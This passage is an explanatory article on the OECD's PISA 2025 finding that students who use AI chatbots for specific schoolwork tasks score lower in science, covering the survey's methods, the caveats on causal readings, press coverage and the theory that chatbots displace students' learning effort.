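# What the OECD found about students who use AI chatbots for schoolwork

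## What PISA measures and how to read its scores

On 8 September 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published the results of PISA 2025, its international test of 15-year-olds. The OECD reported that students who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT for specific schoolwork tasks, like summarising a text or drafting an answer, scored on average about 20 points lower in science than students who do not. Students who use chatbots every week for more general help with learning scored about the same as non-users.

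The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that collects statistics and compares public policies. It first ran PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, in 2000 and normally repeats it every three years, testing science, mathematics and reading each time. Ministers and newspapers follow the results closely, but the students have less at stake. They do not revise for the test and it does not affect their grades, according to Andreas Schleicher's *PISA 2025* (2026), the OECD's overview of the results.

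### The 2025 round

More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. ("Economies" covers participants such as Macao that are not countries.) Each round concentrates on one subject. In 2025 this was science, so the chatbot finding concerns science scores.

PISA tests a sample of each country's 15-year-olds, not all of them. Organisers sample schools first, then students within each school. The *PISA 2025 national report for England*, led by researchers at Oxford and University College London, reports that the aim there was 40 pupils per school and that 5,619 pupils in 183 schools took part. Statisticians then weight the results so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the student population, even if the sample includes too many or too few of its members. The 760,000 students who took part worldwide represent about 33 million.

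The test lasts two hours, and each student answers questions in two subjects. Nearly everywhere, students take it on a computer, which selects later blocks of questions based on how well the student did on earlier ones. Some questions are multiple-choice and others require a written answer. In science, students explain natural phenomena, judge the design of an experiment, interpret its data, and decide whether to trust a source of scientific information.

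Students take the science test without a chatbot. The test also has none of the tutorials, feedback and examples that students can learn from during a separate test of computational problem solving, new in 2025. A science score therefore reflects what a student can do alone, even if a chatbot improved their homework all year.

Students also fill in a questionnaire, which takes about 35 minutes and asks about their homes, attitudes and habits, including how they use chatbots. The OECD's information on chatbot use comes from these answers, not from logs of what students typed. Some students will have misremembered how often they use a chatbot, and some may have played down a habit that their teachers dislike.

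Pupils in England sat the test between February and May 2025, and pupils in Wales and Northern Ireland sat it that September and October. The answers therefore describe how students used the chatbots of 2025, which were weaker than those available when the results came out.

### Score points and years of learning

A PISA score is a position on a scale that the OECD keeps comparable from one round to the next. It can't be a simple count of right answers because students answer different questions. The average science score across OECD countries in 2025 was 482 points, according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*. Four Chinese regions that took part as a single entrant (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang) had the highest average, 597, and Rwanda had the lowest, 317.

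The OECD also divides the scale into proficiency levels, most of them about 75 points wide. Level 2, which begins at 410 points in science, is the baseline. A student at this level can give a simple scientific explanation of an everyday event and find evidence in a graph that supports a claim. About three-quarters of students in OECD countries reach Level 2.

Whether a gap between two groups is large depends on how widely individual scores vary. The usual measure of this is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance between a student's score and the average. On average across OECD countries, a student who outscores 90% of students in their country scores 258 points higher than one who outscores only 10%. If scores follow a bell curve, that difference is about 2.56 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is close to 100 points. The standard deviation varies by country and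 is only 63 points in Cambodia.

The OECD also compares score differences with time in school. It estimates that students around the age of 15 gain about 20 points over a year of schooling. The latest estimates come from ten countries and economies and account for differences in gender, family background and immigrant status.

At 20 points per year of learning, a gap of 28 points equals 1.4 years. The OECD (2026) similarly equated a 28-point fall in reading scores with "about one and a half years of learning". At 100 points per standard deviation, the same gap is 0.28 of a standard deviation. On a bell curve, a student that far below the average outscores about 39% of students, compared with 50% for an average student.

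The conversion into years is rough, because students in some countries gain far more points in a year than students in others. Here is what the same 28 points would amount to at the science rates that the OECD estimated for six of the ten places:

| Country | Science points gained in a year | 28 points, in years |
|---|---|---|
| Scotland | 28.1 | 1.0 |
| England | 24.5 | 1.1 |
| Austria | 22.4 | 1.3 |
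| Ireland | 19.7 | 1.4 |
| United States | 13.8 | 2.0 |
| Serbia | 13.7 | 2.0 |

Even these national rates are uncertain. With its margin of error, the Scottish figure ranges from about 15 to 41 points a year. There is also no reason to expect students to keep up the same pace for two or three years. For these reasons, the OECD advises against using a single number to convert any score difference into years of schooling.

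The OECD's own summary of the results describes the 20-point chatbot gap as "equivalent to being around one year of schooling ahead". The phrase is easy to grasp, but it can suggest that chatbot users have lost a year of school, which a gap between two groups of students of the same age does not show. The standard deviation is a safer unit because it implies nothing about time and allows a rough comparison with experiments that used other tests.

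In PISA results, a difference is "statistically significant" if a gap at least that large would turn up by chance less than one time in 20 when no real difference existed. PISA's samples are so big that quite small gaps can pass this test, so a statistically significant difference may still be too small to matter.

### What "after accounting for socio-economic status" means

Students from better-off families tend to score higher. The OECD measures family background with its index of economic, social and cultural status (ESCS), which combines the parents' years of education, the status of their occupations, and the family's possessions at home. In the 2022 round, the OECD gave the three parts equal weight and set the scale so that the average student in OECD countries scores 0 and one unit equals one standard deviation.

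The index is strongly linked to test results. In 2025, students one unit higher on the index scored on average 36 points more in science across OECD countries. The most advantaged quarter of students in each country outscored the least advantaged quarter by an average of 85 points.

Suppose now that chatbot users and non-users come, on the whole, from different kinds of families. Part of any gap in their scores may then have nothing to do with chatbots. Researchers deal with this by regression, a method that finds the formula that best fits the students' results. A simple version looks like this:

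*score = a + b × use + c × ESCS + e*

Here *use* is 1 for a student who uses chatbots and 0 for a non-user. *a* is the predicted score of a non-user with average family background, *c* is the number of points associated with one extra unit of ESCS, and *e* covers everything else that makes students' scores differ. *b* is the gap between users and non-users with the same ESCS, or the gap "after accounting for socio-economic status".

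In an invented example, users score 28 points lower than non-users and are a quarter of a unit lower on the ESCS index. At 36 points per unit, the difference in family background is associated with 9 of the 28 points, which leaves an adjusted gap of 19. Adjustment can also widen a gap, as it would if the users were instead a quarter of a unit higher on the index, which would make the adjusted gap 37 points.

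Adjusting for family background shrinks some score gaps much more than others. The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* reports that students in schools that lacked digital resources scored 13 points lower in science than other students before the adjustment and 2 points lower after it, so nearly all of that gap was associated with family background. Victims of cyberbullying scored 59 points lower than their peers before the adjustment and 48 points lower after it. In many of its analyses, the OECD also adjusts for the average background of the students at each school, because a school's intake can matter as well as a student's own family.

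This kind of adjustment corrects only for the variables in the formula. Within a typical OECD country, socio-economic status accounts for 12% of the variation in science scores. Most of the rest falls into *e*, which includes the effects of a student's earlier achievement, interest in the subject and luck with teachers. If chatbot users differ from non-users in any of these ways, the adjusted gap still includes the effect of that difference.

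### Association and cause

An association is a tendency of two things to occur together, such as using a chatbot for particular schoolwork tasks and scoring lower in science in PISA 2025. The causal effect of chatbots on a student's score is the difference between the score the student gets after using them and the score the same student would have got without them, but nobody can observe both.

Randomised trials can avoid this problem. Researchers randomly assign some students to use a chatbot and others to work without one. With enough students, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured, so a later difference in scores can be attributed to the chatbot. In PISA, by contrast, the students (or their teachers and parents) decided who used chatbots. PISA also tests each student only once, so there is no earlier score that might show whether chatbot users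 were already behind.

A lower average among users could have several causes. Chatbots may have hindered learning, or students who were already struggling may have turned to chatbots for help. A confounder, a factor that affects both chatbot use and scores, may also explain the pattern. For example, students with little interest in school might both hand more of their work to a chatbot and learn less for other reasons. More than one of these explanations may be true.

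PISA found that chatbot users score lower, but without other evidence it cannot establish that chatbots lower scores. The same difficulty arises elsewhere in the 2025 data. Students who see their classmates distracted by digital devices in science lessons tend to feel less at home at school. The OECD acknowledges that it is unclear which causes which, since distraction may weaken a student's sense of belonging, or students who feel they do not belong may be more easily distracted.

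### Countries with sampling warnings

In the results, an asterisk follows the names of Albania, Canada, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and the United States. The OECD's *Important note regarding countries participating in PISA 2025* urges caution with their figures because each missed at least one of the sampling standards. Those standards require at least 85% of the sampled schools and 80% of the sampled students to take part, and allow a country to exclude no more than about 5% of its students. The missing students may differ from those who sat the test, which could skew a country's results.

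Asterisks depend on expert judgement as well as numerical limits. The United Kingdom (without Scotland) excluded 7.6% of students, well over the limit, but it has no asterisk, and the OECD accepted its results in full. The OECD's *Reader's Guide* explains that technical and sampling experts reviewed the evidence and recommended how to treat each case.

The problems with the American sample are among the most serious. Too few schools and students took part, and schools excluded too many students. The OECD calculates that, in the most extreme cases, the missing schools could have shifted results by about 15% of a standard deviation in either direction, and the missing students, separately, by about 16%. Each shift is roughly 15 points on a scale with a standard deviation near 100. Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026) reports that the true American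 average might be higher or lower than the published one, and that only Albania's results are similarly uncertain.

These warnings matter less for the chatbot finding than for a ranking of countries. The OECD average counts each member country equally, so an error of 15 points in one country's score moves the average of 38 countries by less than half a point. Comparisons between groups of students within one country are also more reliable than comparisons between countries, though they can still be wrong if, for example, the weakest students among chatbot users were the most likely to miss the test.

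Another gap in the United States data is that more than 40% of the students who took part never received the questionnaire, partly because of decisions by individual states. The OECD therefore left questionnaire results out of its country note on the United States, so the note does not compare American students who use chatbots with those who do not.

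## What PISA 2025 found about chatbot use and science scores

The chatbot finding comes from four questions in the student questionnaire. They were new in 2025 because tools such as ChatGPT only became public in late 2022. PISA therefore has no earlier answers for comparison.

### The questions

The questionnaire asked students how often they used AI chatbots in their schoolwork for four purposes:

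- to summarise a text they had to read
- to conduct preliminary research on a new topic
- to draft texts for writing assignments
- "to help me learn"

For each purpose, students chose one of five answers. The lowest was "never or almost never" and the highest "every day or almost every day". The three in between were for students who used a chatbot once or twice per year, per month or per week.

Summarising, research and drafting are specific tasks, but "to help me learn" can cover almost anything else. One student might mean an explanation of photosynthesis, another practice questions, and another the answers to a worksheet. Even for drafting, a student who asks for an opening paragraph and then rewrites it gives the same answer as one who hands in a whole essay written by ChatGPT.

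None of the questions mentions science, so a student who drafts history essays with a chatbot every day counts as a daily user even if they do all their science homework without one. The result tables listed in the OECD's *Annex B1. Results for countries and economies* cover chatbot use and scores in science and computational problem solving, but not scores in reading or mathematics. Reading would be a more natural subject to check for students who have chatbots summarise their texts.

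### How many students use chatbots

Using a chatbot "to help me learn" was the most common of the four. On average across OECD countries, 46% of students do so at least once a week, according to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*. The Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025* gives the averages for all four purposes, along with Scotland's much lower figures:

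| | OECD average | Scotland |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly or more, to help me learn | 45.5% | 29.8% |
| Weekly or more, for preliminary research | 31.2% | 16.1% |
| Weekly or more, to summarise a text | 29.7% | 15.5% |
| Weekly or more, to draft written work | 28.8% | 12.5% |
| Never or almost never, for any of these purposes | 14.0% | 32.0% |

Almost-daily use is less common. The OECD puts it at about one in five students.

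Chatbot use varies widely between countries. In Japan, almost 40% of students never or almost never use a chatbot for any of the four purposes, compared with 4% in Viet Nam, according to *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, a Bloomberg report in the Malaysian newspaper The Star. In Viet Nam, 52% of students draft written work with a chatbot at least once a week, the highest share that Schleicher mentions. The share is above 40% in nine other places, including Singapore, Thailand, Macao, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Of these ten, only Türkiye belongs to the OECD. In 20 countries and economies, more than half of students draft with a chatbot no more than twice a year.

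The OECD classifies students as users or non-users separately for each purpose, so a non-user for drafting may use a chatbot every evening to prepare for tests. In Scotland, 62% of students never or almost never draft with a chatbot, but only 32% avoid chatbots for all four purposes. Nearly half of the Scottish non-users for drafting use chatbots for at least one of the other purposes. Only 14% of students in OECD countries don't use chatbots at all, so when the OECD compares users and non-users on a specific task, it is mostly comparing different ways of using chatbots.

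### Scores by purpose and frequency

For each specific task, students who did not use chatbots scored higher in science than those who did, on average across OECD countries. The gap was about 20 points with all users grouped together, from students who draft with a chatbot twice a year to those who do so every day. The pattern was less simple when the OECD compared the average scores of students who gave each of the five answers.

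Bloomberg reports that students who never or almost never draft with a chatbot scored 509 points, while those who do so every day or almost every day scored 481. This 28-point gap is larger than the general figure of 20 because it leaves out everyone in between.

Bloomberg describes the gap as adjusted for socio-economic status. This fits the OECD's chart of scores by frequency of use, which runs from 470 to 510 points. According to the chart's note, the adjusted scores are predictions from regressions that account for students' socio-economic status. Schleicher gives a rounded figure of 20 points but doesn't say whether it is adjusted. The adjustment may widen the gap, since students who never use chatbots tend to come from less advantaged families.

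The 28-point gap is about a third of the 85-point gap between the most and least advantaged quarters of students. It is large enough to matter, but the two groups overlap heavily, so many students who draft with a chatbot every day score higher than the average non-user.

For summarising and research, non-users have the highest science scores, followed by moderate users, who use a chatbot between about once a month and twice a week. Students who use one only once or twice a year, or almost every day, score lower than moderate users. Among students who draft with chatbots, moderate users also score higher than the others, but by a smaller margin.

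Students who use a chatbot "to help me learn" once or twice a week score about the same as non-users, after accounting for socio-economic status. Those who use one almost every day, or twice a month or less, score lower than non-users. The OECD's broad category of moderate use doesn't suit these results well, because it combines monthly and weekly users, whose scores compare differently with those of non-users.

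| Purpose | Users compared with non-users | Highest-scoring users |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising a text | Lower | Once a month to twice a week |
| Preliminary research | Lower | Once a month to twice a week |
| Drafting written work | Lower | Once a month to twice a week, by a smaller margin |
| "To help me learn" | Weekly users about the same, others lower | Once or twice a week |

The Star differs slightly from the last row, reporting that weekly users outperform all their peers, including non-users. The two accounts are compatible if weekly users have a lead that the OECD considers too small to count.

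The low scores of the least frequent users are harder to explain as an effect of chatbots. Having a chatbot summarise two texts a year hardly changes how a student studies, yet these students score lower than those who have one summarise texts every week. Something else about them probably accounts for much of the difference. They may be less engaged with school, or some may have ticked an answer without much thought.

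The OECD ran a separate regression for each purpose, so the estimate for drafting does not hold summarising or research constant. Students who draft with a chatbot every day probably often use it for summaries too, in which case the same students lower the average for both tasks. The gaps therefore should not be added together to predict that a student who does all three would score 60 points lower than a non-user.

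Differences between countries cannot explain the pattern on their own, because the OECD average gives each country the same weight in every group. Japan, for example, has many non-users and high scores, but its scores raise the average for daily users as well as for non-users. The gap therefore reflects differences between students in the same country.

### Countries that differ from the average

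In most countries and economies, non-users for the specific tasks outscore users. The size of the gap varies, however, and in some places it runs the other way. Schleicher gives four examples for drafting:

| Country or economy | Science score of frequent drafters, compared with other students |
|---|---|
| New Zealand | 36 points lower |
| Canada | 29 points lower |
| Macao | 21 points higher |
| Thailand | 24 points higher |

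In Thailand and Macao, frequent drafters are students who use a chatbot for drafting at least once a week. For Canada and New Zealand, Schleicher describes students who do so "on a fairly regular or daily basis", which may be a slightly different group. He does not say whether his four figures account for family background. The figures are good evidence that the direction of the gap differs between countries, but weaker evidence of how much it differs.

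Canada and New Zealand also both carry the OECD's asterisk for missing a sampling standard, which makes their gaps less certain.

The positive gap appears in both strong and weak school systems. Macao has one of the highest average science scores in the world, at 541 points, while Thailand's average of 432 is well below the OECD's. In both, more than 40% of students draft with a chatbot every week, well above the OECD average of 28.8%. Where drafting with a chatbot is that common, the students who do it may differ less from their classmates, or may even be the more ambitious ones, but four examples are too few to test this idea.

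Thailand and Macao are not OECD members, so they don't count towards the OECD average. The widely reported 20-point gap mainly describes wealthy countries where most students do not draft with a chatbot every week. Any explanation for the gap must also account for places like Thailand and Macao, where frequent drafters score higher. If chatbots do lower scores, then either other differences between students there must be large enough to hide the effect, or those students must use chatbots in less harmful ways.

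### Limits of the students' answers

Students may misreport their chatbot use, and the effect on the measured score gap depends on the kind of error. If students simply misremember, some heavy users are counted as non-users and some non-users as heavy users, which makes the groups more alike and the measured gap smaller than the real one. If strong students are more likely to hide their use, for instance because they have more to lose from a charge of cheating, the non-user group includes high scorers who do use chatbots, and the measured gap is too large. Researchers cannot tell from PISA data which error is more common.

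The questions also measure how often students use chatbots, which is a poor guide to how much of the work the chatbots do. A student who asks one question a day belongs in the same top category as a student who hands over all their homework. The Scottish Government notes that the answers show how often students report using AI, not whether they used it appropriately or whether it improved their learning.

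The four questions also didn't cover when students began using chatbots. A student who first tried ChatGPT a month before the test could give the same answers as one who had used it for two years. If chatbots affect learning, the effect on these two students would presumably be very different. A science score at 15 also reflects about ten years of schooling, most of it before chatbots existed.

The results describe only 2025, when many students were still working out what chatbots were good for and schools were still deciding what to allow. Since then, the tools have improved and the rules have changed. More capable chatbots might explain topics better or make it easier for students to avoid them, and the 2025 answers cannot show which has happened. The OECD plans to publish further analysis in 2027, including the full results of its test of learning with digital tools, but this will draw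 on the same round of answers.

### Students who skipped the questions

The published science scores are hard to reconcile. The OECD average was 482 points, but students who draft with a chatbot almost every day scored 481. If that is roughly the lowest score of the five groups, the average of all five should be well above 482.

A rough calculation confirms this. Since 14% of students never use a chatbot for any purpose, at least 14% never draft with one. If these students scored 509 and everyone else scored 481, the average would be 485. But many more than 14% must never draft with a chatbot, and moderate users score higher than daily users, so the average for all students who answered the question is probably above 490.

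The most likely explanation is that low-scoring students skipped the question more often. Their test results count towards the overall average of 482, but they are not in any of the five groups. If their scores are low enough, the averages of all five groups can look too high by comparison.

PISA's results by immigrant background almost certainly have the same feature. In the United Kingdom, students with and without an immigrant background both averaged 517 points in science, according to the OECD's *Executive Summary*, but the national average was 511. The two groups together would average 517 whatever their sizes, so the national figure must include other students, with much lower scores, whose background the OECD doesn't know. The same is true of Canada, where the two groups averaged 518 and 514 and the country as a whole averaged 510, and of New Zealand, where the groups averaged 517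 and 515 and the country 509.

Students who never sit the test create a similar problem. In its country note on Spain, where schools excluded 7.9% of students, the OECD (2026) warns that high levels of exclusion probably make results look better than they should. Students who skip questions can distort the averages of the groups the OECD divides respondents into, although they do not distort a country's overall average in this way.

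The adjustment for family background may contribute too. It excludes students without a value on the ESCS index, who may also be low scorers. The predicted scores also depend on the ESCS level at which the OECD calculates them, but this effect is unlikely to be large. One unit of ESCS is associated with 36 more points in science, so the OECD would have to use a level about 0.3 units above the real average to raise every group by 11 points.

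The OECD lists tables of missing answers for socio-economic status, home possessions and immigrant background, but none for chatbot use, so it is unclear how many students skipped the chatbot questions. Skipped questions therefore remain a probable but unproven explanation for the high averages.

They could also affect the gap itself. Suppose that a third of the students who answered never draft with a chatbot and average 509 points, while the other two-thirds average 487. Suppose also that 15% of all students skipped the question and that they average 410. These numbers are invented, apart from the 509, but they do produce an overall average of 482. The measured gap is 22 points. What it would be if everyone had answered depends on who the missing students are:

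| If the students who skipped the question are... | Gap between non-users and users |
|---|---|
| one-third non-users, like those who answered | Non-users 19 points ahead |
| all users | Non-users 38 points ahead |
| all non-users | Non-users 12 points behind |

Both extremes are very unlikely. Students skip questions because they are tired, bored or slow readers, and such students probably include both chatbot users and non-users. If so, the true gap is close to the published one. But the published gap is only 20 points, so a modest imbalance among the missing students could change it noticeably.

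### How the press reported the finding

The press covered the results widely in September 2026, and some of the coverage presented the association as an effect. In *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, published in the American magazine Fortune, Hong (2026) wrote that PISA had found that AI "has led to a decline in multiple student skills" and a drop in test scores. The title in the page's code, which search engines can display, is "AI is hurting student test scores". The OECD did not make that claim, and the article itself quotes the OECD's warning that the results "do not necessarily imply a negative impact of AI use on science performance".

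Science scores, which the chatbot finding is about, also barely dropped as chatbots spread through schools. The average in OECD countries fell by only 3 points between 2022 and 2025, a change so small that the OECD calls performance stable. Reading scores fell sharply, by 14 points, but they had been declining since around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Hong acknowledges that AI is not responsible for the whole decline and that scores were falling long before chatbots.

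PISA 2025 found that students who draft with chatbots had lower scores than students who don't. It tested each student once, so it could not show whether their scores had fallen. The summary of the Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) nevertheless reads: "Where the machine wrote the essay, scores fell". This wording implies that the chatbot wrote the essay, although PISA asked about drafting, which can mean much less. PISA also found an association between lessons in checking AI output and higher scores, which the summary presents as a remedy by adding that scores fell "unless lessons taught them to check it".

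The Peoples Gazette's *Students who don’t use AI for schoolwork getting good grades* (2026), from Nigeria, makes a different mistake by calling PISA scores grades. The distinction matters because a chatbot can raise a student's homework marks.

The Star's headline is more accurate. It says that students who use AI "get worse test scores", which fairly describes the association, at least for the specific tasks. The article then calls the results some of the broadest evidence so far that AI "could be hurting children's learning". The word "could" makes this defensible, but the article leaves out the obvious alternative, which Schleicher raises in the OECD's overview, that students who were already struggling may be more likely to use chatbots.

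The OECD described the results more carefully than most newspapers did. Its press release compares students who "say they did not use AI" to draft text with those who say they did, making clear that the data are self-reported. In its summary, the OECD calls the relationship between AI use and performance "complex" and distinguishes between specific tasks and general use.

The OECD described these findings more carefully in some places than in others. The web page for its video *PISA findings on artificial intelligence use reading skills and learning* (2026) states that "higher performing students tend to be those who do not use artificial intelligence". This describes an association, but it is too broad, because weekly users who want help with learning do as well as non-users, and in Thailand and Macao students who frequently use chatbots for drafting do better than their classmates. Schleicher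 also writes that students in Canada and New Zealand scored fewer points "when they used AI chatbots", which wrongly implies that the same students were tested with and without the habit.

The causal language in the press also had a source at the OECD. In the OECD's *Foreword* to the results, Schleicher moves directly from the lower scores of chatbot users to the argument that students learn through "productive cognitive struggle" and that technology which removes the struggle "will undercut students' development". Bloomberg and Fortune both quoted from this passage alongside the PISA figures. The theory may be right, and research supports it, but comparing the science scores of users and non-users does not test it.

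## The view that chatbots take over the work of learning

One explanation is that chatbots cause at least part of the gap. On this view, students learn by doing the mental work that schoolwork requires, so a student who gives that work to a chatbot learns less, even if the homework they hand in is better.

### Who holds the view

Its best-known supporter is Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's Director for Education and Skills and the head of PISA. In his foreword to the OECD results, he compares learning to exercise: "we do not become fit by watching sports but by doing sports". He does not want to keep chatbots out of education, and writes that if schools get this right, AI becomes "a scaffold, not a crutch". Teachers use "scaffold" to mean temporary help, such as a hint or an outline, which they withdraw as the student becomes able to manage alone. A "crutch" here means help that the student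 keeps relying on and so never learns to do without.

In his overview of the results, Schleicher warns that AI used poorly becomes "a shortcut that bypasses the very cognitive work education is meant to develop", but he calls the PISA data a "mixed bag" at best. He urges caution even without proof of harm, arguing that few countries would give millions of children a new vaccine without clinical trials, yet schools adopt new technology with far less scrutiny. He has also put his warning more strongly. Euronews (2026) ran an interview with him under a headline about AI "hollowing out" young people's capabilities.

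Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, takes a firmer view. Its *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026) lists excessive use of AI among the causes of stagnant and falling results. David Edwards, the federation's general secretary, says it "results in children outsourcing their learning and their thinking to a bot". The statement does not define excessive use, and the only evidence it gives is PISA's associations. The federation also campaigns for governments to hire more teachers, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though that does not make the conclusion wrong.

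According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the OECD's *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, a review of research on generative AI in education, concludes that using AI as a shortcut can displace mental effort and weaken the skills behind deep learning. A passage quoted in The Star's *AI chatbots can improve student performance* (2026) refers to "risks of metacognitive laziness and disengagement that may deter skill acquisition".

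### The proposed mechanism

The argument runs as follows:

1. Recalling, summarising and drafting strengthen a student's memory and understanding.
2. A chatbot supplies the summary or draft without that effort.
3. The result reads so smoothly that the student overestimates how much they have learned.
4. The weakness shows when the student takes a test without a chatbot.

The evidence is strongest for recall. Psychologists have repeatedly found that deliberately trying to remember something, which they call "retrieval practice", strengthens memory more than rereading does. In an experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006), university students read a short passage and then either reread it or wrote down as much as they could remember. Five minutes later, the students who had reread the passage recalled 81% of it, compared with 75% for those who had practised recalling it. A week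 later, the students who had reread it recalled 42%, compared with 56% for those who had practised recall.

The psychologist Robert Bjork calls conditions like these "desirable difficulties". They slow students down or lower their marks during practice, but help them remember more later. Spreading study over several days is another example. But a difficulty is desirable only if the student can overcome it. A student who cannot follow a chapter at all may learn little by struggling on, and a chatbot's explanation might help.

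The evidence that summarising helps students learn is weaker. John Dunlosky and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten study techniques and rated self-testing as highly useful but summarising as only slightly useful, partly because many students do it badly without training. The evidence for drafting is stronger. Steve Graham and colleagues (2020) combined 56 experiments and found that writing about science, social studies or mathematics raised students' learning by about 0.3 of a standard deviation.

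PISA also provides a little evidence. It asked students whether they test themselves or summarise material without looking at their notes, as part of a broader measure of how they set goals and plan their studies. Schleicher reports that students who rate higher on this measure tend to score higher in science, but that there is no such association in more than two dozen education systems.

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to a tool, such as writing a shopping list instead of memorising it. It often helps by freeing attention for something else. Whether it harms learning depends on whether the student hands over the skill they are supposed to practise. A calculator lets a student concentrate on the physics in a physics problem, but a student who uses one for an arithmetic exercise doesn't practise arithmetic. Similarly, a student who has a chatbot draft an essay may lose little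 if the essay was meant as practice in checking facts, but a lot if it was meant as practice in building an argument.

Students are also poor judges of what they have learned. In a second experiment by Roediger and Karpicke, the students who only reread a passage were the most confident that they would remember it but remembered the least a week later. A clear summary from a chatbot could create the same false confidence, as a study by Urban and colleagues (2024) suggests. Students with ChatGPT thought a task was easier and put less effort into it, and the more useful they considered ChatGPT, the less accurately they judged their own learning.

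The last step concerns how students perform on a test without help. The recall experiments suggest that the harm from skipping effort appears only after a delay, which would explain how a student can get good homework marks and poor exam results. Those experiments did not involve chatbots, so a school trial in Türkiye and a long-term study of students in China test this step more directly.

### The metacognitive laziness study

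Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, for example by planning an essay, noticing that a paragraph makes no sense, or checking a draft against the instructions. *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "metacognitive laziness" for the habit of leaving this to AI as well.

Researchers randomly assigned 117 university students, all of whom spoke English as a second language, to four groups. Everyone spent two hours reading about education and AI and writing an essay in English, without special help, and then had an hour to revise it. While revising, one group could consult ChatGPT, another could chat with an expert in academic writing, a third had software that checked their writing, and the last had no help. The researchers set up ChatGPT to give advice and not to write the essay.

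| Outcome | Result for the ChatGPT group |
|---|---|
| Improvement in essay score | About 2 points more than each of the other groups |
| Knowledge of the topic | No significant difference |
| Applying the knowledge to a new field (AI in healthcare) | No significant difference |
| Interest in the task | No significant difference |

The students with ChatGPT wrote better essays but did about as well on the knowledge tests as those who had no help. This fits the claim that a chatbot can improve a student's work while leaving their knowledge unchanged, but it does not show that ChatGPT reduced learning. Each group had only 25 to 35 students, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in learning in either direction.

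The evidence for laziness is indirect. Fan and colleagues inferred what the students were doing from their clicks, keystrokes and page views. Students using ChatGPT tended to switch between the chatbot and their essay, while those without help more often returned to the reading materials. Yet the ChatGPT group looked at the instructions and marking criteria more often than the group without help, and did about as much planning and monitoring. The researchers acknowledge that they had no established measure of metacognitive laziness.

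The design is also a weak test of Schleicher's concern, because every student had done the reading and written a full draft before ChatGPT became available. A student who asks a chatbot for the first draft skips much more of the work. Some participants still skipped some of it by pasting ChatGPT's example sentences into their essays, which may account for part of their higher essay scores.

### An example: two ways to summarise a chapter

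Suppose that a teacher asks two students of similar ability, Maya and Tom, to summarise a textbook chapter on how carbon moves between the air, plants and oceans. Maya gives the chapter to a chatbot, reads the summary once and hands it in. Tom reads the chapter and writes his own. If the view is right, the results might look like this:

| | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | 5 minutes | 40 minutes |
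| Quality of the summary | Clear and complete | Clumsy, with one point missing |
| Confidence afterwards | High | Mixed |
| Two weeks later, without notes | Recognises the main terms | Explains how the main ideas fit together |

Two weeks later, they take a test in which they have to explain why a graph of carbon dioxide in the air dips every northern summer. Tom can explain that growing plants take in more carbon dioxide than they release, because he had to work out how plant growth affects the air when he wrote his summary. Maya remembers from the chatbot's summary that plants absorb carbon dioxide, but she has never had to connect this to the seasons. The Hindustan Times describes this kind of loss as AI handing over "the answer before memory can build it".

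The outcome depends on details that PISA's questions do not cover. If Tom had copied sentences from the chapter, he might remember no more than Maya. If Maya had used the 35 minutes she saved to test herself on the chapter, she might have done better than Tom. The view therefore also depends on the assumption that most students do not spend the time they save on other learning. This is plausible for many 15-year-olds, but PISA did not ask students how they used that time.

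### The proposed feedback loop

Some supporters think the harm could get worse over time. In Fortune, Hong argues that students who read less critically find it harder to notice when a chatbot's answer is wrong or incomplete. If they also let the chatbot do their reading and reasoning, they get less practice and their reading may weaken further. When they miss a mistake, they have no reason to check the next answer or rely on the chatbot less.

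The loop is Hong's argument and not a PISA finding, although the OECD has a related concern. Schleicher reports that 37% of students believe in checking sources but would put common sense ahead of scientific evidence, and he worries that they may accept AI answers at face value. In eight countries and economies, including Cambodia, Kenya and Lebanon, at least 10% of students rely on common sense and do not check sources. These figures describe attitudes and don't show how often students accept a wrong answer from a chatbot.

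If the loop exists, weak readers who use chatbots heavily should fall further behind over time. PISA cannot show whether this happens because it tests each student only once. The loop also starts with students who already read poorly, so part of the gap between users and non-users would have existed before any of them used a chatbot. More accurate chatbots would weaken the loop because students would have fewer mistakes to miss, but students would still lose the practice.

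### How well the view fits the PISA results

If chatbots take over the work of learning, students who use them to draft and summarise should score lower than those who do this work themselves, and on average across OECD countries they do. The view also fits the finding that weekly users who want help with learning score about the same as non-users, since asking for an explanation or practice questions need not replace a student's own effort.

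This view explains the scores of rare users less well. They lose almost no practice to chatbots but score lower than moderate users, which lost effort alone cannot explain.

The size of the gap is also a problem for this view. Students who took the test in spring 2025 could have used ChatGPT for two and a half years at most. At the OECD's rough rate of 20 points a year, a typical student gains about 50 points in that time. If chatbots had caused the whole 28-point gap between daily drafters and non-users, they would have cancelled more than half of that gain. One study habit seems unlikely to have so large an effect, especially as students also learn science in lessons. An effect of a few points would be more plausible.

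Supporters can reply that lost effort is not the only thing that affects scores. Rare users may score low for reasons unrelated to chatbots, while heavy use lowers the scores of daily users. Other PISA results make this plausible. The OECD found that students who rarely use chatbots for specific tasks are less likely than non-users to seek help with their learning. Motivation to learn is generally highest among weekly users, and students who use chatbots to a limited extent report less curiosity than daily users.

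For daily users, the same results give this view some support. These students tend to be more curious and to come from more advantaged families, which would normally go with higher scores, yet they score lower than moderate users. Something must be offsetting those advantages, and lost practice is a plausible explanation.

Earlier achievement, which PISA did not measure, could also explain the differences in scores. If supporters of this view attribute rare users' low scores to other differences between students, they have to accept that such differences may also lower daily users' scores.

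## The view that the gap reflects which students use chatbots

A student who cannot follow a chapter has more reason to ask a chatbot for a summary than a classmate who understands it at first reading. Students who write slowly, or who start an essay the night before it is due, also have more reason to use a chatbot. If such students use chatbots more than others do, users will score lower than non-users on average, even if chatbots have no effect on learning.

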